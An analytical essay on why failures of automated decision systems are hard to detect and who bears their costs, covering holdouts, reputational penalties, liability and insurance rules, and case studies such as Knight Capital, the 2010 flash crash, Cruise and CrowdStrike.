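As a system spreads through an industry, there are also fewer rivals without it to use for comparison. With 100 similar firms whose losses are independent, a comparison works best when 50 use the system and 50 don't. When 95 use it, the reader needs about five times as many weeks of data for the same chance of detecting a failure, and when 99 use it, about 25 times as many. The last few firms without the system are also likely to be unusual. They may be very small, nearly bankrupt or in a specialised market, and the reader can't correct for all of these differences.

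Firms and branches rarely adopt a system on the same day. Those that adopt late can serve as a comparison for those that adopt early, especially if the order of adoption is unrelated to how well they were doing. This works for failures that appear before the late adopters switch. If the last branch switches six months after the first and bad loans take a year to default, every branch will be using the system before the defaults appear.

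Operators can also compare each new version of a system with the last, as they do in a staged rollout, and can repeat the comparison for as long as they release new versions. This won't reveal a fault that both versions share, as would happen if every version since 2024 had refused good applicants from a particular town.

One advantage of automated systems over people is that an operator can easily rerun them on old cases. A bank can have a program decide 100,000 past applications again overnight, whereas a loan officer who has already seen an application can't come to it fresh. D'Amour makes this contrast, and also shows that the replay stops being informative for applicants whom the original decision-maker refused. Applicants may also change their behaviour. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a population that responds to whatever rule is in force, so data collected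 under the loan officers may not describe the people who would apply to a program.

### Who pays for a holdout

An operator can preserve a baseline by leaving a small random share of cases, called a holdout, to the old procedure. This is cheap for a large firm. Suppose an insurer's staff make costly errors on 5% of claims and its new program makes them on 6%. Each error costs $3,000, so the program adds $30 in error costs to the average claim and saves $20 in staff time. On a million claims a year, the insurer loses a net $10 million. To have an 80% chance of detecting the extra errors, it has to leave about 2,950 claims to its staff, which costs $59,000 in staff time.

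A small insurer can't do this. It needs nearly as many held-out claims, and more if the program handles too few claims to measure its error rate precisely. With 10,000 claims a year, it would have to give half of them to staff for about 15 months. It would lose half the staff time it bought the program to save, and by the end the supplier would probably have replaced the version being tested.

A holdout can also show roughly how many more people one process wrongly refuses than another, even though nobody sees how the refused applicants would have turned out. D'Amour explains why, drawing on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues on trials in which people decide with or without AI advice. The same arithmetic works when a program decides for one group, provided that its decisions take effect. Suppose a bank randomly sends 5,000 applicants to loan officers and 5,000 to a program. The officers approve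 3,000, of whom 2,850 repay. The program approves 3,200, of whom 3,000 repay. Nobody knows how many applicants in each group would have repaid if approved, but because the bank divided them at random, that number, *R*, should be about the same in both. The officers wrongly refused *R* − 2,850 people and the program *R* − 3,000, so the program wrongly refused about 150 fewer.

On the earlier figures, the program is still worse for the bank. It makes a profit of $1.2 million with 200 defaults, while the officers make $1.5 million with 150. D'Amour notes that defaults mostly hurt the lender, while wrong refusals mostly hurt the applicant, so one may reasonably ask the bank whose harm it is counting.

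To learn about people whom both the officers and the program refuse, the bank would have to approve some of them at random and accept the losses. Choosing whose outcomes to collect could make this cheaper. In a test on loans with known repayments, Mansouri hid some of the outcomes and then revealed about 16% of them. Revealing those that most affected the estimate of risk removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, while revealing the same number at random removed 16%. However, Mansouri's method is for recovering outcomes that already exist, such as hospital records held elsewhere. A refused loan has no outcome, so the bank would have to lend the money to get one.

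Running the old procedure in parallel on every case costs more than a small holdout, since the firm pays for both the staff and the program. Firms may accept this for a few weeks around a changeover, which is long enough to catch a program that gets obvious cases wrong but too short to catch one that becomes less accurate over several years. The staff may also lose interest once they know their decisions have no effect.

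Even a cheap holdout has opponents inside the firm. A manager convinced that the program is better will see every held-out claim as wasted money. The developers in METR's study, who were wrong about the effect of their tools after months of using them, suggest how strong such a conviction can be. The insurer's lawyers may worry about producing a document that proves the program harms customers. If the holdout reveals a failure, rivals using the same program can learn from it without paying for the test. Each firm will therefore test less if it expects its rivals to do the testing.

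Competition tempts firms to end a holdout even when doing so saves little. If customers in the holdout wait three days for a decision that everyone else gets in a minute, some will go to a competitor. A firm that ends its holdout keeps those customers immediately, and any failure it then misses may not cost it anything for years.

A regulator could remove much of this disadvantage by requiring every large operator to keep a holdout for decisions that can do serious harm, and by pooling the results. If ten insurers use the same program and have similar claims and staff, each could leave about 300 claims to its staff and learn nearly as much from the pooled results as one insurer would from leaving 3,000. The regulator would have to introduce the rule while the insurers still employ people who can settle a claim.

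## Who bears the loss: the operator, its customers or third parties

An insurer's profits fall when its claims program overpays, but claimants bear the loss when it underpays. A holdout could reveal both kinds of error, but a rival that looks at the insurer's profits may conclude that the program works very well even if it underpays thousands of people.

The loss from a failure may fall on the operator, its customers, or third parties who have no contract with the operator. The boundaries between these groups are not always clear. Someone who is refused a loan, for example, never becomes the bank's customer. People who claim state benefits are like customers who can't leave. They include the welfare recipients whom Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly billed and the unemployed people whom Michigan's benefits system falsely accused of fraud.

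### What the operator's accounts show

Suppose a firm with a yearly profit of $100 million adopts a system that saves it $10 million a year but does $30 million of harm a year, a net loss to society of $20 million a year. The effect on the firm's accounts depends on who bears the harm.

| Who bears the $30 million | Profit in the first year | Profit in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | $80 million | $80 million |
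| Customers, a fifth of whom leave after a year | $110 million | $88 million |
| Customers who don't notice | $110 million | $110 million |
| Third parties | $110 million | $110 million |

In the last two rows, a rival that reads only the accounts will see a 10% rise in profit and want the same system. If 20 firms adopt it, together they cause $600 million of harm a year, yet judging by its own results, each firm appears to have made the right choice.

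Knowing about the harm might not stop rivals from adopting the system, because a rival would still gain unless it expected to pay more than a third of the $30 million.

Bearing the loss also gives the operator a reason to find the cause. A $5 million repair that prevents $30 million of harm a year saves a firm money only if the firm pays for that harm. A firm that doesn't pay may even prefer not to look for the cause, since its findings could help the victims in court. A firm that finds the cause may still keep it secret, especially if its rivals are losing money to the same fault.

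Customers can pass some of their loss back to the operator by leaving, but only if they notice the harm and can switch to another provider.

### What investors penalise

Investors could penalize a firm for harming outsiders by marking down its shares. To find out whether they do, researchers measure how much market value a firm loses when news of its misconduct comes out, then subtract the fines and compensation it has to pay. They attribute the remainder to lost reputation, meaning that investors expect customers, suppliers and lenders to deal with the firm on worse terms.

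*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that when firms broke environmental law, their market losses were about as large as their legal penalties, so damage to reputation explained little or none of the loss. The following figures come from a summary of the same title by Mirova, a fund manager. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. The first press report of an allegation cut the firm's value by an average of 1.69% over two days. Where the penalties were known, they averaged 2.26% of the firm's market value, more than the average fall in its shares. When cases that reached the press only at settlement were excluded, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero. The loss rose with the eventual fine or damages and had no clear relation to the type of harm, so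 investors seem to have been estimating what the firm would have to pay.

The same researchers had earlier found that damage to reputation accounts for over 90% of what firms lose when they commit fraud. The victims of those frauds did business with the firm, unlike most people who live near a polluting factory.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the environmental study and confirmed its results. In more recent data, share prices fell by less, and the reputational penalty was still insignificant. Average legal penalties had risen in money terms but shrunk relative to the value of the firms that paid them, which is discouraging if only the law makes polluters pay.

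News of environmental cases often reaches investors in stages, as an allegation, a charge and a settlement, so researchers can miss part of the loss. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) avoided this by studying Britain between 2001 and 2011, when financial regulators normally kept an investigation secret until it was over and then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. The sample fell from 341 cases to 40 after the removal of those involving individuals or unlisted companies, those in which news had leaked and those with other complications.

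In 26 of the 40 cases, the firm had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products. These firms lost an average of 2.62% of their value over three days, while their fines and compensation came to about 0.31%. At those rates, a firm worth £1 billion would have lost about £26 million, including about £3 million in fines and compensation. In the other 14 cases, the firm had wronged third parties, for example by failing to guard against money laundering. Those firms paid larger fines on average (0.19% of their value against 0.13%), yet their shares rose by 0.24%, which is indistinguishable from no change. The pattern held when Armour and colleagues put back most of the cases they had excluded, although the gap narrowed.

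Fourteen cases are too few to show that investors ignore harm to third parties. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so the true effect could have been a fall of nearly 2%. Half of the 14 were failures to report transactions properly, which rarely leave an identifiable victim. A firm whose software had injured a stranger might have fared worse. Armour and colleagues suggest that the small rise may have reflected investors' relief that the firm had not cheated its customers.

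All these studies concern misconduct, and customers may forgive a faulty program more readily than a dishonest salesman. But the same reasoning applies to honest errors. A customer who already has a loan has reason to check their account if they hear that the bank's program miscalculates interest, but not if they hear that it wrongly refuses applicants.

The British study's companion column on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that regulators should fine firms much more heavily for harming third parties than for harming customers. This seems right for deterrence. Where customers and investors already impose a penalty nine times the fine, the regulator mainly has to publicise the facts, but where they impose none, the fine has to provide all the deterrence.

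### Recalls and the firms around them

A product recall usually begins with a danger to customers, and the loss soon spreads to other firms. In a preliminary draft, *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2013) examined 816 American recalls of food, drugs, medical devices, cars and consumer goods from 2006 to 2010. The recalling firms lost an average of 1.72% of their value, or $286 million, in the 11 trading days around the announcement. Their sales then fell compared with those of similar firms, and they spent more on advertising. The draft cites earlier research on car and drug recalls, which found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of a recall.

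Suppliers that depended on the recalling firm for sales lost 1.23%. They lost more if they had invested in equipment or skills specific to that customer. Rivals' shares also fell slightly, and tended to fall further when the recalling firm's shares fell further. Kini and colleagues suggest that investors feared stricter regulation or a loss of confidence in the whole type of product. By contrast, the reputations of Mexican restaurants near Chipotle's contaminated branches improved.

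Companies that suffer from their rivals' failures won't necessarily take more care, because a careful company loses value along with the careless ones and can't prevent this by improving its own product. It has more to gain from a common standard that binds everyone, which may be why industries sometimes ask for regulation after a scandal.

The supplier result may not apply to AI. A company that sells one base model to thousands of firms doesn't depend on any one of them, so a failure at a single customer will barely affect its sales unless somebody traces the failure to the model.

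Kini and colleagues also found that recalls were more common among firms with larger market shares. One explanation is that a firm can let quality slip when its customers have few alternatives. Similarly, a bank that automates its complaints department can expect to lose fewer customers if the only other bank in town has done the same.

### Aircraft and ships

In his 1984 book on accidents in complex systems, the sociologist Charles Perrow compared flying with shipping, where accidents are much more common. Wallace and Briggle's encyclopedia entry on the book, *Normal Accidents*, lists the social differences to which he attributed this: the degree of government regulation, the pressure on crews to keep to schedules, the social status of the people who travel by air and by sea, and first mates' being less willing than copilots to question their captains. Much of the technology that made flying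 safer, such as traffic control, could have worked at sea, but shipping didn't use it.

According to Ohio University's *Book Review*, Perrow divided the victims of accidents into four groups: the people who work on the system, its users, bystanders, and future generations. Passengers killed in an air crash are users. They are the airline's customers, some are rich or well connected, and anyone who might buy a ticket can imagine being among them. A cargo ship carries few or no passengers, so when it sinks or spills its cargo, the victims are mainly its crew and people along the coast, who buy nothing from the shipowner and may live in a country that has no authority over the ship.

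This is a plausible account of why safety improved faster in the air, but the two industries differ in too many other ways to show how much it matters who the victims are. According to a review of safety at sea by Hetherington and colleagues (2006), Perrow himself gave other reasons: the way crews are organised, economic pressure, the structure of the industry, insurance, and the difficulty of regulating it internationally. A ship is subject to the laws of the country whose flag it flies, so an owner who dislikes one country's rules may be able to register in another. But an airline that wants to land in New York has to satisfy American regulators wherever it is based.

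### A stranger's injury and a hidden loss

Harm to a third party can be legible if the victim is one identifiable person who is injured immediately. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

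The pedestrian dragged by a Cruise driverless car was not a customer, and Cruise was not at fault for the first collision. But the time, place and vehicle were never in doubt, and no other driver could have caused the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had not at first shown it the part of the video with the dragging; Cruise disputed this. Although the crash was easy to see, the regulator needed Cruise's recording to establish what the software had done.

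Cruise took its whole American fleet off the road, recalled the software in 950 cars, and lost its chief executive and about a quarter of its staff by the end of the year. In 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and Cruise agreed to pay another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

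The two fines were trivial beside that sum. Losing permission to operate did far more damage within weeks, before any court could decide what Cruise owed the victim. The collision accounts for at most part of the $10 billion, because Cruise was already losing large amounts of money, and General Motors gave the cost of expansion and growing competition as its reasons for leaving. The concealment also makes it hard to say how regulators would have treated an honest company with the same fault.

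A failure can be legible even when the operator loses nothing at first, and a regulator can then impose a loss. A state can order a robotaxi off the road the same day, for example. But few firms that delegate decisions need a permit for the system that makes them, so a state may have no equivalent power over a program that screens job applicants.

Conversely, an operator can bear a loss in full without anyone else learning of it. Suppose a retailer's purchasing program orders $20 million too much stock. The retailer sells the surplus at a discount and mentions only a difficult season in its annual report. If it is privately owned, it may not even publish a report. A firm can also arrange its business so that some harm never enters its record. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, describes petrochemical companies that hired outside contractors for their most dangerous maintenance work. The industry's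 safety statistics didn't include the deaths of the contractors' employees.

Firms also have some influence over the explanation. Perrow argues that accident investigations are often "far from disinterested" and blame the lowest-ranking people involved. An operator that bears the loss from its own failure has equally strong motives to discover the real cause and to publish a more convenient one.

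### How the law moves losses back to the operator

The law can make an operator pay for harm to others through liability, compulsory insurance or fines, though each fails in predictable circumstances. Liability lets victims sue, and compulsory insurance ensures that there is money to pay them.

Liability is of little use against a firm that can't pay the damages. Imagine a start-up with $5 million in assets and a system that has a 1% chance each year of doing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the start-up can lose only its $5 million, so its own expected loss is $50,000 a year. It would refuse to spend $200,000 a year on a safeguard that eliminated the danger. The problem is worst in firms already in trouble, which gain the most from cutting corners because they have so little left to lose. Kini and colleagues found that firms with more debt had more recalls,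 which fits this pattern.

If the law required the start-up to carry $100 million of insurance, the insurer would need about $1 million a year to cover expected claims. If the insurer reduced the premium for firms with the safeguard, the start-up would install it. The premium also turns the expected cost of a rare disaster into a yearly expense, which the firm's owners can see before anybody is hurt. An insurer that covers many firms may also detect shared faults from their pooled claims.

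This depends on the insurer bothering to distinguish safe firms from dangerous ones. Perrow describes a large reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, which found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by assessing risks. It cut its property inspectors and encouraged the rest to sign up dangerous buildings to bring in more premiums. The trading profits exceeded the extra losses, but the public suffered more fires and explosions. Wallace and Briggle say insurance may also make shipowners complacent, because improving a ship to prevent its loss can cost more than replacing it.

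Victims must also prove that the system caused their loss, which is sometimes impossible. At the hospital where 40 patients died, faults in the sepsis tool caused ten of the deaths. If nothing in the records distinguishes those ten from the others, each family can show only a 25% chance that the faults were responsible. Civil courts in Britain and the United States generally require more than 50%, so all 40 families would lose. If the faults had caused 25 of the deaths, the chance would be 62.5% and all 40 families might win, including 15 whose relatives would have died anyway. Some American courts avoid both results in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of survival.

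If a pricing program overcharges two million customers by $15 each, they lose $30 million in total, but nobody will pay a lawyer to recover $15. The customers could sue as a group if the law lets them. Armour and colleagues note that investors' lawsuits were almost unknown in Britain during the period they studied because the legal system lacked procedures that make group claims practical. A group claim also needs members who know they were harmed, and someone whom a program wrongly rejected for a job usually doesn't know.

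Regulators can impose fines without a plaintiff, so fines are the natural remedy for small or scattered harms. They must be large enough to account for the breaches that regulators miss. Suppose a breach saves the operator $10 million and causes $30 million of harm, and regulators catch one such breach in five. The fine must exceed $50 million to make the breach unprofitable, and reach $150 million to make the operator bear the full harm on average. A court may find a fine that large disproportionate.

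When the law puts a loss on the operator, the operator may also pass it on to its customers. *Environmental Violations in the Power Sector* (2024) links power companies' violations to higher electricity bills, with no effect on the companies' operating income, though competition reduced the burden on consumers. Perrow made a similar point about nuclear power stations, whose owners knew they could recover most of the cost of an accident from their customers.

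### AI liability and insurance in 2026

No general law in the United States makes operators pay for all harm their AI systems cause, so victims mostly rely on ordinary negligence, contract and product liability law. In California, Assembly Bill 316 took effect in January 2026 and prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The company can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it, and those questions are usually harder to settle.

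SB 53, California's law on frontier models, does little to make developers bear the losses their models cause. It limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation, although purely financial harm becomes reportable only at $1 billion, and it doesn't require developers to carry insurance. The state does require companies that test driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds.

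The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes the link excessively difficult to prove. These rules would help some of the sepsis victims' families. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that go on sale after that date.

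The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a lending program therefore can't claim compensation under the directive. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims over AI systems easier to bring, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI in general liability policies. Some specialist insurers sell separate cover for AI errors, but they have few past claims to base prices on.

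When an insurer excludes AI from its policies, a large company has to pay for its AI's failures itself, which gives it a stronger reason to prevent them. A small company may go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid. In both cases, the insurer no longer receives the claims, so it loses the chance to notice that the same system is failing at several firms.

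## Flash crashes and trading-software failures measured against the six properties

When a trading firm's software buys the wrong shares, the firm owns them and bears any loss without a court having to assign it. Trading also leaves a record of exact times and public prices. Its failures should therefore be among the easiest to learn from, and people often mention two of them together. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US broker, traded billions of dollars of shares that nobody had asked for. On May 6, 2010, prices across the US stock market collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Knight's failure was one firm's mistake, while the 2010 crash involved many firms' programs reacting to one another, and the program that regulators named as the trigger was doing what its user had told it to do.

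### Knight Capital

Knight and its customers accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. One of its main systems was a router, a program that takes an order and sends smaller orders to exchanges until it has bought or sold the full amount. In a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, traced the fault back nine years. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

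1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted how many shares an order had already obtained. Power Peg had relied on that count to know when to stop. Nobody tested it after the move.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that it could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule that a second person should check.
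4. The programme began on August 1. Seven servers handled its orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it couldn't tell that it had finished.

Over the next 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades, or about 19,000 each. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted, although it still had to close these positions after the trading stopped.

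Almost everything about Knight's failure made it easy for outsiders to understand. The loss was enormous and began when the market opened. The baseline was also simple. A working router would have filled 212 small orders and left Knight with no large positions, so the fault accounts for nearly all of the loss.

Knight's own staff had more trouble seeing what was wrong. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, one of its systems sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff could see a huge position building up, but it was hard to tell where it was coming from because Knight used the account for several kinds of unmatched trades. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight's positions eventually exceeded $6 billion. The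 monitoring screen didn't show the limit, gave no automatic warning and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The technicians then guessed, reasonably but wrongly, that they should remove the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg started up on those as well. For those 45 minutes, Knight knew that it was losing money but not why. Knight had installed the new code on a few servers at a time from July 27, but this staged rollout gave no warning because the orders that triggered the fault didn't arrive until the exchange's programme started.

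Knight's orders also harmed some other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. The SEC notes that some traders got worse prices than they would have without Knight's orders and some got better ones, but it published no total for either group. Exchanges cancelled the trades in only six stocks, so Knight bore most of its loss, and traders who had sold to it at inflated prices in the other stocks kept the money.

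Several of Knight's errors pass the but-for test. The loss would not have happened if the technician had updated the eighth server, if Knight had deleted the old code in 2003 or tested it in 2005, or if someone had acted on the e-mails. A rival does not need to decide which error was the cause, because all of them happened inside one company and each suggests a precaution the rival can take.

### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

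The flash crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length and adds an analysis of every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before it.

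Markets were already falling that afternoon because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further falls. Its program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly that meant selling.

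Under a rule like this, selling can lead to more selling. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program tries to sell 900. If the buyers don't want to hold that many and resell them to one another until volume reaches 20,000, the program tries to sell 1,800, although no new buyers have arrived. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

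By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and unfilled buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of that morning's level. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in it for five seconds. Prices steadied, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Some firms that normally stood ready to buy had withdrawn, and sell orders were filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that those firms had posted only because the rules required them to post something. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, went from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and back to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, about 0.3% of all trades in that period, took place at prices 60% or more away from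 those at 2:40.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, point out that someone who looked only at the day's opening and closing prices would not have known that any of this happened. Investors who check their funds once a month would have seen only a poor month. A sudden failure is legible only to people whose records are taken at intervals no longer than the failure itself.

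People who watch prices all day can miss smaller crashes. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, found 148 of them in 37 leading French shares in 2013, about four per share, and none had triggered the exchange's safeguards. In one example, shares in the engineering company Technip fell 2.35% in 15 minutes and then partly recovered. The price had made a larger ten-second move that morning, while fluctuating with no overall trend, than any during the fall. Bellia and colleagues detected the crash by dividing the price's average drift by its volatility, so that many small steps in one direction added up. The CUSUM method for detecting a rise in weekly losses works in much the same way.

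### Fifteen years of argument about the cause

Twelve days after the crash, the regulators had only hypotheses. In *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), CFTC and SEC staff listed six lines of inquiry. They explained that although trading happened in microseconds, nobody had standardised the data or fully automated its collection. They had found no sign of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, but couldn't completely rule them out. They had noticed one trader that only sold, but added that it and others had made hedges of similar size before.

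By September their account centred on that trader's sale. CME, which owns the Chicago exchange, objected that the sale was legitimate and that its 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running (quoted on the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010).

These percentages are less reassuring than they sound, because most of the volume was contracts passing back and forth. According to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020) by SIFMA, a securities industry trade body, about 140,000 contracts changed hands between 2:41 and 2:44 while traders reduced their holdings by only about 2,000. The sale is better compared with the number of contracts the middlemen were prepared to hold. In the published version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined holdings of all the E-mini's middlemen did not exceed 6,000 contracts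 on any of the four days. The program had sold nearly six times that by 2:45.

Many people blamed the crash on high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts from their behaviour on the previous three days and measured, second by second, how their holdings moved with prices. The relationship didn't change when prices collapsed, so the researchers concluded that these traders had not caused the crash. In a 2014 revision, they added that the traders had made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could reach them.

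High-frequency traders may still be partly to blame even though their trading pattern didn't change, since the same trading may do little harm in a calm market and a great deal in a falling one. Bellia and colleagues found the opposite in their French sample, where high-frequency traders set off many of the small crashes and deepened others. Their sample covers different shares in a different year, so the two findings may both be right. The E-mini evidence is also less independent of the official account than it looks, because the regulators based part of that account on an early version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues, two of whom had been CFTC employees. After that version appeared, the CFTC cut off academics' access to the data, and Kirilenko and colleagues could no longer measure what the fast traders had cost the slower ones.

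A third explanation is that arbitrage between markets broke down. When the same share trades on several exchanges, or a fund and a futures contract follow the same index, traders known as arbitrageurs buy wherever the price is lower and sell wherever it is higher. This keeps prices together and lets a big seller in one market reach buyers in all of them. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, offer "suggestive evidence" that arbitrage failed and left the seller dependent on local buyers. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports from the same research that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. That fits the theory, but arbitrageurs might also have abandoned a share because it was about to crash for some other reason.

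In April 2015, almost five years after the event, the US government charged a new suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded on his own account from London. He had placed large orders to sell E-minis at prices too high for anyone to accept, intending to cancel them. This practice, called spoofing, can mislead other traders about how many sellers there are. The Department of Justice and the CFTC alleged that his orders had contributed to the crash.

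Aldrich and colleagues tested this using every order in the ten price levels on each side of the market, timed to the millisecond. Sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices far from the current one, where orders had almost no effect on later prices. They concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao, and that even if he did cause it, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. They sided with the official account and built a simulation in which a large sale in an unsettled market was enough to produce a crash.

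They also acknowledged the limits of their analysis. Nobody can rerun that afternoon, and outsiders have never seen the trading programs' code. If some of those programs were searching for signals in distant orders, Sarao might have influenced them, and no later analysis could disprove it. Aldrich and colleagues also found an unexpected delay in reports of trades in a large index fund. The reports began to arrive late at about the time the crash started and were eventually 90 seconds behind. Prices recovered soon after the data feed began to label the late reports as delayed. The delay may have scared traders away, or it may have been just a symptom of heavy trading.

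Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. The plea didn't settle what caused the crash, because spoofing is illegal whether or not prices collapse afterwards, but it changed how people remember the event. In 2020, SIFMA named spoofing among the main causes given in the official study, which regulators had published four and a half years before anyone charged Sarao.

The sale by Waddell & Reed is the best-supported explanation for the crash. It was far larger than the middlemen could absorb, its timing fits, and Aldrich and colleagues found the official account consistent with much more detailed data. But it would not have done such damage if the market had not already been nervous. "There was no one culprit", wrote Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, in *Crash Cart* (2010). The dispute matters less to fund managers. Whatever else went wrong, selling $4.1 billion of anything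 with no limit on price is a bad idea, and a rival fund could learn this in September 2010 without waiting for economists to agree on the cause. It is harder for exchanges and high-frequency traders to know what to change, because the competing explanations imply different changes.

### Who paid for the flash crash

The losers were mainly people who sold while prices were low. Many had left "stop-loss" orders with their brokers, which sell a share automatically once it falls to a chosen price. These orders are meant to limit losses, but most don't guarantee any particular sale price.

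That evening, the exchanges cancelled the trades at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40. About 70% of the securities involved were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like a share. Under this cut-off, someone who sold a share worth $40 at 2:40 got it back if they had sold it for $15.90, but not if they had sold it for $16.10. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that many more trades at badly depressed prices stood.

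According to preliminary figures from the SEC (2010), about 77,000 trades worth $608 million took place between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices 10% to 30% below a reference price. If that reference was the 2:40 price, the sellers lost roughly $80 million to $170 million, depending on how far below the reference price each trade was, and the buyers gained the same amount. The total is well below Knight's loss, and it was spread over tens of thousands of trades.

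The following spring, listeners told Marketplace (2011), a US radio programme, that their stop-loss orders had left them with huge, unexpected tax bills, because selling a share that has risen over the years makes the gain taxable.

The crash was extremely costly for the large seller, according to Menkveld and Yueshen, so the firm whose program probably set it off did pay for some of the damage. But Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, called it a "very profitable day" for high-frequency traders, according to ICI's *SEC Chairman* (2011). If those traders' programs did deepen the fall, the traders had no financial reason to change them.

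### Four more failures, and a comparison

On October 15, 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped 0.16 percentage points and rebounded between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. Yields fall when prices rise, so prices jumped and then fell back, the reverse of a flash crash. Five public bodies investigated and found no single cause. Early in the Asian trading day on October 7, 2016, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, investigated and also found no single cause. It called the episode "a new data point in what appears to be a series of flash events" in a passage that Bellia and colleagues quote.

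Citigroup's error on May 2, 2022, had a much clearer origin. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and by mistake created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a program, which followed the mistaken order and sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled it. Swedish shares briefly fell by about 8%. Citi lost about $48 million, and two years later British regulators fined it £61.6 million.

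In a failure outside trading, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers on July 19, 2024. A bug in its automated program for checking updates let it through. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes and soon published a detailed explanation, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the outage cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines alone claimed $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that its contract capped its liability to Delta at less than $10 million and that Delta's own decisions had slowed its recovery.

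The table scores all six failures. The scores are judgments, and the reasons for the less obvious ones follow.

| Failure | Speed | Size | Localization in time | Attribution | Baseline | Loss borne by operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | High | High | High | Low | High | Medium |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | High | High | High | High | High | High |
| US Treasury bonds, 2014 | High | High | High | Low | High | Unknown |
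| Sterling, 2016 | High | High | High | Low | High | Unknown |
| Citigroup, 2022 | High | Medium | High | High | High | Medium |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | High | High | High | High | Medium | Low |

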